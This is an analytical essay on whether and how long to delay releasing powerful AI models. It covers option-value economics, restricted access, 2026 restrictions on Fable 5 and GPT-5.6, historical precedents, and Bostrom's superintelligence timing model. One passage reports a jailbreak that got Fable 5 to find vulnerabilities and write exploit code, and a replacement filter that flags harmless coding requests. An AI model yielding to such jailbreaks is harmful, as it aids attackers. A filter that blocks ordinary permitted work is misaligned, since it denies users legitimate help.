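Work on genetically modified crops comes closest to the objection from delay, because it counts the permanent benefits of using a new technology. The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler defined these as the permanent costs of the old technology that the new one avoids, according to *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops*. For example, a crop that needs less pesticide may prevent lasting damage to farmers' health. A medical AI model would likewise have a permanent benefit if it prevented deaths that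 would occur under existing care.

Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible Costs and Benefits of Transgenic Crops*, applied this approach to sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller, which the European Union was then considering for release. Nobody knew the permanent environmental cost, so they calculated how high it could be before the crop was no longer worth releasing. This limit ranged from €50 to €212 a year per hectare planted, depending on the country. That was between 27% and 80% of the crop's reversible benefits, so a permanent cost could justify holding the crop back even if it was smaller than those benefits. They doubted that the real cost exceeded the limit.

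The same method suits AI models because their dangers are hard to measure. A regulator can calculate the probability of harm above which waiting is worthwhile, which is 6.7% in the example, and judge from the evidence whether the model's risk is higher, rather than ask the developer for the probability itself.

In *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, Hanson complained that it wasn't clear whether the three meant irreversibility itself or the irreversibility effect. Critics of AI restrictions confuse the two when they treat a death during a delay as a lost option.

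### Learning that comes only from use

All these calculations assume that the decision-maker learns more while waiting. Two economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions about this and lead to different advice. Both are about how fast an economy adopts AI, so they apply to publishing model weights only by analogy.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will come, at the same pace however many sectors have switched. They find that society should start with a few sectors and speed up adoption once it is fairly confident that no disaster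 will come.

The best path to full adoption can take decades. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then cannot switch back, and the damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, the best path takes almost 60 years.

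Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for their surprising result that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay at the start makes little difference. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a faster-improving technology should instead spread sooner.

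These results rest on assumptions that conflict with the objection from delay. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that switches in year 40 loses only the years it missed. In terms of the developer's example, *s* is always 1. The model also assumes that society learns simply as time passes, so waiting always adds knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, or might add to the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse.

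They also show that private firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Likewise, a developer that profits from publishing and bears little of the harm could publish when waiting would be better overall, counting the effects on everyone.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in period one equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nothing is learned if nobody uses it. He compares this "learning by doing" with the process Acemoglu and Lensman assume, which he calls "lab learning".

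His equations are easier to follow with numbers. Let full adoption yield 10 a period and, if AI is harmful, cause damage of 100 a period, with no discounting. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 10%. Now suppose that adoption teaches and that the planner can reverse it. At a 15% chance of harm, full adoption loses 5 on average in period one. In period two it yields 8.5, because the planner withdraws AI if it has proved harmful. The early loss is the price of the knowledge, and it is worth paying up to a chance of harm of about 18%. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives 22%, but his own payoff equation gives 18%.)

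If adoption is irreversible, the planner also has a reason to hold back, and partial adoption is usually best. At an 8% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere begins with about 64% of the economy, because adoption can't be undone. At 11%, a planner who would otherwise have adopted nothing begins with about 45%, in order to learn.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks learning in the lab works for products that behave in use much as they do in trials, as many drugs do, but works less well when the effect depends on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

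Testers can measure some dangerous abilities in advance, such as whether a model gives accurate help with growing a pathogen. Learning about these abilities by doing would mean waiting for someone to attempt an attack, which could be catastrophic. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for social and economic harms that build up gradually and that a regulator can correct.

The argument from learning through use is also strongest where adoption is reversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, so the argument supports opening a hosted service early more than it supports publishing weights early. But some lessons come only from publication, such as what thousands of outsiders build once they can retrain the model. A developer can anticipate part of this by retraining its own copy, or by testing the model without safeguards, as DeepSeek's policy requires.

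*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a third option, a pilot project, to a business's choice between adopting AI and waiting. Tewari, who works at the venture firm Omega Venture Partners, assumes that a pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but builds skills that the business could not get by watching others. A pilot is then better than waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. In the developer's example, a closed trial that revealed the truth about the model and benefited nobody would be worth 9 minus its cost. If withholding the model without a trial taught nothing, the developer should pay for the trial if it cost less than 5.

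### Restricted access as a third choice

Trials can benefit the people who take part in them. Suppose the developer offers the model to vetted users on its own servers in period one. This yields half the benefit and causes none of the harm, and the developer learns as much as it did by withholding the model in the original example. Period one is worth 5. In period two the developer publishes the model if it is safe, which is worth 9. The total is 14, compared with 9 for withholding the model completely in period one and 4 for publishing it immediately.

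Restricted access prevents some of the losses from waiting without taking the irreversible step. The table compares the three choices under different assumptions. "Restricted" means one period of restricted access, followed by publication if the model is safe.

| Assumptions | Publish now | Withhold for one period | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Benefit of 16 in period one | 10 | 9 | 17 |
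| A late release keeps 40% of its value | 4 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Only use of the model teaches anything | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Nine later periods; a late release keeps 90% of its value | 76 | 72.9 | 77.9 |

Restricted access ranks first in every row, but much of its advantage comes from the example's assumption that it does no harm. Even if the developer learned nothing from it, restricting access for both periods would be worth 10, more than publishing. That is because it provides half the benefits of the full product with none of the dangers, not because it keeps options open.

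Thieves could steal the weights during the restricted period, and a harmful model would then do its damage anyway. But restricted access is worth less than immediate publication only if the chance of such a theft is above two in three. Weights that the developer withholds completely can be stolen too, so theft does little to favor complete withholding over restricted access.

The assumed half of the benefit is an average over everyone, and people the developer doesn't approve may get nothing. The calculation also leaves out attackers who find a substitute while defenders wait, which is the unequal delay that Commey's model describes. And a vetted group may be too small or too well behaved to show what the wider public would do.

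### Which objections defeat the case for waiting

Forgone benefits and deaths during a delay count against waiting, but they rule it out altogether only if they are larger than the expected harm that waiting prevents. This could well be true of a model with valuable medical uses and modest dangers. It is much harder to show for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because even a small probability of so large a loss can outweigh the benefits of several months' use.

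The objection that waiting teaches nothing doesn't depend on how many deaths the delay causes. Defenders of restriction can answer it by saying what they expect to learn and by when. They could also point to defenses that others will build in the meantime, which would make a later release less harmful even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

Lasting shifts are the stronger objection to waiting because they reduce the value of what the developer is waiting for. If they persist through many later periods, a small shift is enough to make even a short wait a mistake. Evidence that a research field or a market fails to recover from a delay would therefore weaken the case for waiting more than a similar amount of evidence that people merely received benefits late.

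Restricted access holds up better against all of these objections than complete withholding does, but only if the restriction is temporary. With nine later periods and no lasting shift, restricting access for one period and then publishing is worth 86, while publishing at once is worth 76. If the developer never lifts the restriction, ten periods at half the benefit are worth only 50.

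## Whether restrictions are lifted in practice

Premise 2 of the argument for restriction is that a developer or a government can lift a restriction later. The ten-period version of the developer's example gives a rough idea of how often that has to happen. If the developer plans to restrict access for one period, the plan still beats publishing at once as long as the chance that the restriction never ends is below about 28%. Other numbers would move the threshold, but the argument can clearly allow for a few restrictions that are never lifted, though not many.

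### Fable 5, suspended for 19 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only vetted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work could use it. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

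Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the suspension was triggered by a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same exploit task on its older and smaller models and on two competitors' models, and all of them could do it. According to O'Brien, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. Outsiders know the government's reasoning mostly through its critics, so it is hard to judge whether the suspension was a mistake.

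The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government scientists tested the filter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. On June 26, the Commerce Department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. A day later, other agencies had cleared Fable 5 but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026).

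Users regained access to a slightly more restricted model. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and the existing blocks on some cybersecurity and biology work remained. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### GPT-5.6, limited for 13 days

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

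OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT‑5.6 Sol, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company would share customers' names with the government, which would give feedback. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, so it fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI called the limits a "short-term step" and expected to release the model widely within weeks.

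*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that on July 7, after government testing and further meetings, a source told Axios the administration had approved the model's release. OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release.

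The official was relying on an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access, and the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does.

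The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in early August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models but not open ones (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026).

### GPT-2, released over 264 days

The staged release of GPT-2 concerned weights, unlike the two June episodes, which concerned hosted models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and published only the smallest of its four versions. It published the second in May, the third in August and the largest on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI had imposed the delay itself, and it kept its promise to review the decision.

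Even so, the delay partly outlasted its purpose. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own reconstruction of the largest model for anyone to download. OpenAI kept withholding its version, although the people it worried about could get the reconstruction instead.

GPT-3 followed a different course. OpenAI opened it to selected applicants in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021, broadening hosted access as it had said it might. It has not published the weights, but few people now miss them because much better open-weight models exist. Restrictions on AI models commonly stop mattering in this way, without being lifted, though this does not support premise 2.

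### Older restrictions that lasted

Governments and scientists have restricted other technologies for much longer than this. Three cases have clear dates.

During the Cold War the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s American companies could in practice export software only with short, weak keys. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in late 1996 but kept limits on key length, and it did not allow broad exports of strong encryption until January 2000. By 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so the controls had long since failed to keep encryption from foreigners.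 In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked an advisory board to recommend rules. The board reported in May 2016, but the National Institutes of Health did not lift the pause until December 2017, 19 months later. Its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

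The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although it had no formal ban. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labeling and tracing such crops, and those rules came in 2003. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the stoppage had caused undue delay. Approvals for import resumed in 2004, but the Union did not approve another crop for cultivation until 2010. That crop was a potato bred for industrial starch, and a court annulled its approval in 2013.

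| Restriction | What was supposed to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview (2026) | Further testing, within weeks | 13 days |
| Fable 5 suspension (2026) | Nothing stated at the start | 19 days |
| GPT-2's largest weights (2019) | OpenAI's own review | 264 days |
| Bird flu experiments (2012) | The passing of 60 days | 1 year |
| US funding for some virus research (2014) | A new review policy | 3 years, 2 months |
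| European crop approvals (1998) | New labeling and tracing rules | Over 5 years; longer for cultivation |
| US encryption exports | Nothing stated | Decades, until 2000 |

These cases are not a random sample, because long restrictions are easier to remember and dozens of short ones have probably left little record. The three AI restrictions, which were lifted quickly, each concerned one company's product, and the company wanted to release it and could do whatever the decision required. The government restrictions that were lifted slowly covered a whole field, and ending them required many parties to agree on general rules.

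### Why a restriction may stick

One reason restrictions stay in place is that nobody has the job of ending them. The order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no conditions to meet, and several agencies had to agree before it ended. With GPT-5.6, the White House denied that it had granted permission, so formally no official was responsible for lifting the limits. A board was charged with finding a way to end the virus research pause, but the pause still lasted more than three years because the board could only advise. If a restriction has an expiry date, officials have to act to keep it. The 30-day limit in the June order works this way for the government's review, but no similar limit covers the next stage.

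People who benefit from a restriction also defend it. The NSA and the FBI, which found weak encryption easier to read, argued for years against relaxing the export rules. With AI, approved customers have a tool that their competitors lack, and they may not want access widened soon. Officials gain influence over companies that need their goodwill. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that an informal system without published criteria or a right of appeal lets the government choose which companies reach the market. Companies also can't show that they meet criteria they don't know, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the August framework would keep its evaluation criteria secret.

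The people a restriction harms are often hard to identify, because most restrictions begin before anyone outside the lab has used the model. A hospital that never had access can't point to the security flaw it would have found, and a researcher can't name the paper that didn't get written. Fable 5 was an exception. Its users had worked with it for three days before it disappeared, and developers whose automated jobs stopped halfway knew what they had lost. People who can't identify their losses rarely organize, and an official who weighs their interests against the risk of a visible disaster has little reason to take their side.

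*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists ways that a pause on advanced AI could go wrong. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever making it permanent. Bostrom offers two mechanisms. First, people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but decides at the edge to wait another minute. When the launch date arrives, "not today" seems reasonable, and it seems just as reasonable at the next date. Second, delays can continue even if people's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, a long wait always suits them, and by the time it is over, a new group with the same preferences has replaced them.

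Bostrom is writing about superintelligence, and mostly about decisions to stop building it, so his warning applies only in part to withheld models. But his distinctions between kinds of pause apply to them too. A leading company that pauses alone stays ahead only until a rival catches up, which limits how long its pause can last. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it comes from a popular movement against the technology rather than from technical officials. An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development could continue nowhere else. The European crop stoppage, which grew out of public opposition, and the virus research pause, which officials and scientists ran, fit the contrast between popular and technical moratoriums fairly well.

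### Commercial pressure and the 2026 record

One argument that restrictions will be lifted is that AI companies lose money every day they withhold a product they could sell, so they push hard to release it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one actor dominated or an international body controlled the timing.

For hosted models, the 2026 record supports the reply. Both companies objected publicly within hours of their restrictions, and both had staff working with government testers until the restrictions ended. They were also exploring stock market listings, as O'Brien noted, which made it more expensive to leave a flagship model unsold. Industry also had some success in shaping the rules. A May draft of the executive order would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed version allowed 30. Some in industry had wanted 14,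 according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The pressure remained effective after the summer. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, then launched it on September 3 even though it was the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold.

Each restriction on a whole model ended within weeks, but restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities carried over from one generation to the next. Anthropic first limited Mythos to selected partners in April, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In July, the public got the more heavily guarded Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI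 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Keeping these restrictions may well be the right policy, but it is close to the pattern in which outsiders receive each new model and never catch up with insiders, at least in cybersecurity.

Commercial pressure is also an unreliable guide to when a restriction should end, because a company that bears only part of the harm, as Commey assumes of private laboratories, tends to push for release too early. It will also push hardest for models it can sell. Published weights bring in little direct revenue, so a company that withholds them faces less pressure to release them. The August framework leaves out open models, so the record of 2026 contains little evidence about them.

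Two restrictions that ended within weeks are weak evidence about restrictions that could last for years. A restriction imposed in June could have lasted at most six months by December 2026, so the sample could not include a long one. The two cases also involved the same officials responding to the same fear about hacking in the same month, so they should count as little more than one. Even if the cases were independent and 28% of restrictions never ended, there would be about a 50% chance that both of these ended.

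The restrictions most likely to last are the ones least like these two. Once a government has confirmed that a filter blocks a particular jailbreak, it has no further reason to wait, but it can't check in the same way whether society is ready for open-weight models that give good advice on biology. A restriction that depends on judging society's readiness has no obvious end point. The closest precedents are the crop approvals and the encryption rules, which lasted for years after their original reasons had weakened.

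## Lives lost while a beneficial technology is delayed

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, old age and other causes. If an AI system could prevent some of those deaths, the lives lost during a delay could not be recovered. The most thorough attempt to weigh that loss is Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence, which began to circulate in February 2026. Superintelligence roughly means AI far more capable than any person, though Bostrom deliberately leaves the definition open. Launching it would be a much larger step than publishing a model's weights, so his numbers do not apply to the restrictions that companies and governments impose today, but his method can be scaled down to study them.

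### An operation with a high risk of death

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as several critics do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but a patient who survives it gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that everyone now alive will likewise die within some decades if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

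He then puts numbers on the comparison. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person another 40 years. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everybody dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of that. Launching now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

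(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence did little to slow aging and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to one third. If a year of life after the launch is also twice as good as a year now, the highest acceptable risk is two thirds. The 97% figure therefore depends on radical life extension, and someone who expects AI to bring good but ordinary medical progress has no reason to accept it.

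The rule also compares launching now only with never launching, although the best choice may be to wait.

### How long to wait for a lower risk

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the chance of disaster in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model uses three rates. The yearly death rate is 1/40, or 2.5%, before launch (*m*₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful launch (*m*₁). The third rate, *k*, is how fast the risk of disaster falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 rather than 0.1 because the model treats the decline as continuous.

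If the risk from launching is 50% and one more year of waiting lowers it to 45%, the reduction is worth 5% of a 1,400-year life, or 70 years. People also get to live the extra year. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and so losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years. That expected loss is 2.5% of 700 years, or 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better.

Now suppose that the risk has already fallen to 10%. Waiting another year lowers it by only one percentage point, which adds 14 years of life expectancy, plus the year spent waiting. But the 2.5% chance of dying before the launch subtracts 31.5 of the 1,260 expected years, so it is better to launch.

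Somewhere between 50% and 10%, the gain from waiting equals the cost. At a risk of *p*, a short wait gains *kp*/*m*₁ + 1 years of life expectancy per year of waiting, and costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁. Setting the two equal and multiplying by *m*₁ gives

*kp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Life expectancy is longest if the launch waits until the risk has fallen to this level, or happens at once if the risk is already lower. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it reaches the threshold after 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, and after eight months when it starts at 20%. Both figures match Bostrom's table of best delays.

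One entry in the table is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4. A reader who programmed the model independently found the same error.

The threshold depends heavily on the pace of safety research but not on the starting risk, which affects only how long people take to reach the threshold. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the threshold is 69%, and the best choice is to launch immediately even with a 50% chance of killing everybody. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the threshold is about 3.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is 3.9 years. At that starting risk, the waits are longest when research moves at a middling speed.

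Another reader objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that choosing a million would have made immediate launch the best choice in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but in his formula a million years would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because a longer life is a larger loss both for someone who dies before the launch and for someone whom the launch kills. Smaller benefits change the threshold much more. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, they should wait until the risk fell to 6.4%, which would take more than 19 years from a starting risk of 50%.

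In the model, a society can repeat the calculation every year and still launch eventually. A third worry was that it would get the same wait each time, but after one year the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. Real governments may still keep finding reasons to extend a pause, but the calculation does not require them to.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

The calculations so far assume that a year of life counts the same whenever a person lives it, and that people care only about the average number of years. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The table shows the results when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

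| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, while the danger is immediate. It shortens the wait when life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life sooner. The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before, and he bases the size of that decline on health economics.

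None of these changes moves the wait by more than a few years in this case. The results vary much more when safety research is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting at 3% changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and doubling the quality of later life changes it back. A policymaker who doubts that safety research is making much progress can get almost any answer from the model by changing assumptions that nobody can check.

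The best launch date also differs from person to person. In Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch after about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than the averages suggest, although he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

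Bostrom considers one version of fairness that favors a much later launch. Some people think that about 70 years make a full life and that years beyond that add little, so the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose. He replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age because they now bring illness, loneliness and dependence, which the technology would remove. He notes that even under present conditions, more than two thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

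### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Before a system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can probe it, adjust it and use it to help with the work. He expects rapid progress at first, then a slowdown as the easy problems run out.

In one of his scenarios the system is available now. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when progress slows down. The first 1.3 years cut the risk roughly in half, such as from 50% to 26%. For starting risks of 20% or 50%, another year of waiting would then reduce the risk too little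 to make up for the deaths during that year.

He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should reach the capability quickly, then wait a while before deploying the finished system widely. If the system would normally take 20 years to build and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 30% chance of causing disaster fails a test 30% of the time, so the tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is then to base the launch date on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. This usually means launching within a year or two, unless the system starts out very dangerous. He warns that the tests are useful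 only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

A developer that keeps a trained model on its own servers while it runs tests is pausing at the stage where Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good. People who cite the paper against every kind of restriction overlook this part of it. While researchers are learning quickly, his model supports premise 3 of the argument for restriction, that waiting brings knowledge. It gives little support to holding a model back after the learning has slowed. He doesn't claim that his calculations justify any particular policy. A pause in the wrong place could backfire, for instance if it comes so early that people think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters, or if it moves the work to less careful countries.

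### The 97% bargain and the question of consent

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk figure can mean either the chance that a launch kills everyone or the expected share of humanity it would kill. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, pointed out that under the simple rule, killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore be just as good as taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the reader added that it is the less terrible option if future generations matter at all, because the survivors could have descendants.

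Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed. He also suggested that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are identical. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk, since a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one that certainly kills a fifth of humanity. Bostrom's answer doesn't change his arithmetic, but he concedes that an increase in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

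The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers Bostrom's whole exercise reckless. Bostrom says he looks only at the interests of people alive today, and Häggström calls this a kind of "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that readers will take as advice. Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95% or even 1%.

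Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides about the operation and is the only one who can die from it, whereas a launch of superintelligence would put everybody at risk, including people who are young, healthy and content. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of every person. When a LessWrong reader raised a similar objection about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that one can analyze the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come out of a far from ideal process.

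Häggström's demand is hard to dismiss when everyone might die, but it gives less guidance about ordinary AI models. Companies don't ask the public before publishing weights that criminals might use, and neither companies nor governments ask patients before withholding a model that might help them.

LessWrong readers also disputed whether someone who delays a cure does any harm. One argued that delayed medical progress is only a forgone benefit, just as a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients who die that year. Another replied that a person who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government that forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine does the same. The distinction matters for blame, because a company that keeps its own weights private is more like the retiring scientist, while a government that stops a willing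 company from serving its customers is more like the gunman. But the deaths are a permanent loss in both cases, so a comparison of policies has to count them.

Bostrom models the possibility that death rates fall without superintelligence, though several readers thought he had left out this alternative, which they found the most attractive. If death rates fall for other reasons, it makes sense to wait longer for a safe launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. Under his basic formula, if better medicine halved the death rate, the risk threshold would fall from 19% to 10%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would lengthen from 9.4 years to 15.3. Some of that better medicine could come from existing AI models. Wide access to useful models today is therefore compatible with great caution about superintelligence, and may even mean that fewer people die during the wait.

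### Counting people who do not exist yet

All of these calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. The difference matters a lot because a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from living.

In 2003, Bostrom worked out the impersonal case, which counts possible future lives. Humanity could one day settle other star systems, and he conservatively estimated that every second of delay in doing so loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk (the danger that humanity goes extinct or permanently ruins its prospects) by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades.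 If the usable future is a billion years long, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. An extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years. If the future is longer, the equivalent delay is longer too.

Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view, which focuses on people now alive, leads to a different conclusion from the impersonal view. It requires balancing the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that these people die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper works out that balance in detail and leaves the impersonal view for later.

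Even slight concern for the future changes the best launch date. The LessWrong reader who programmed the model tested this by supposing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people should launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice should wait 11 years, which lowers their life expectancy to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's table covers.

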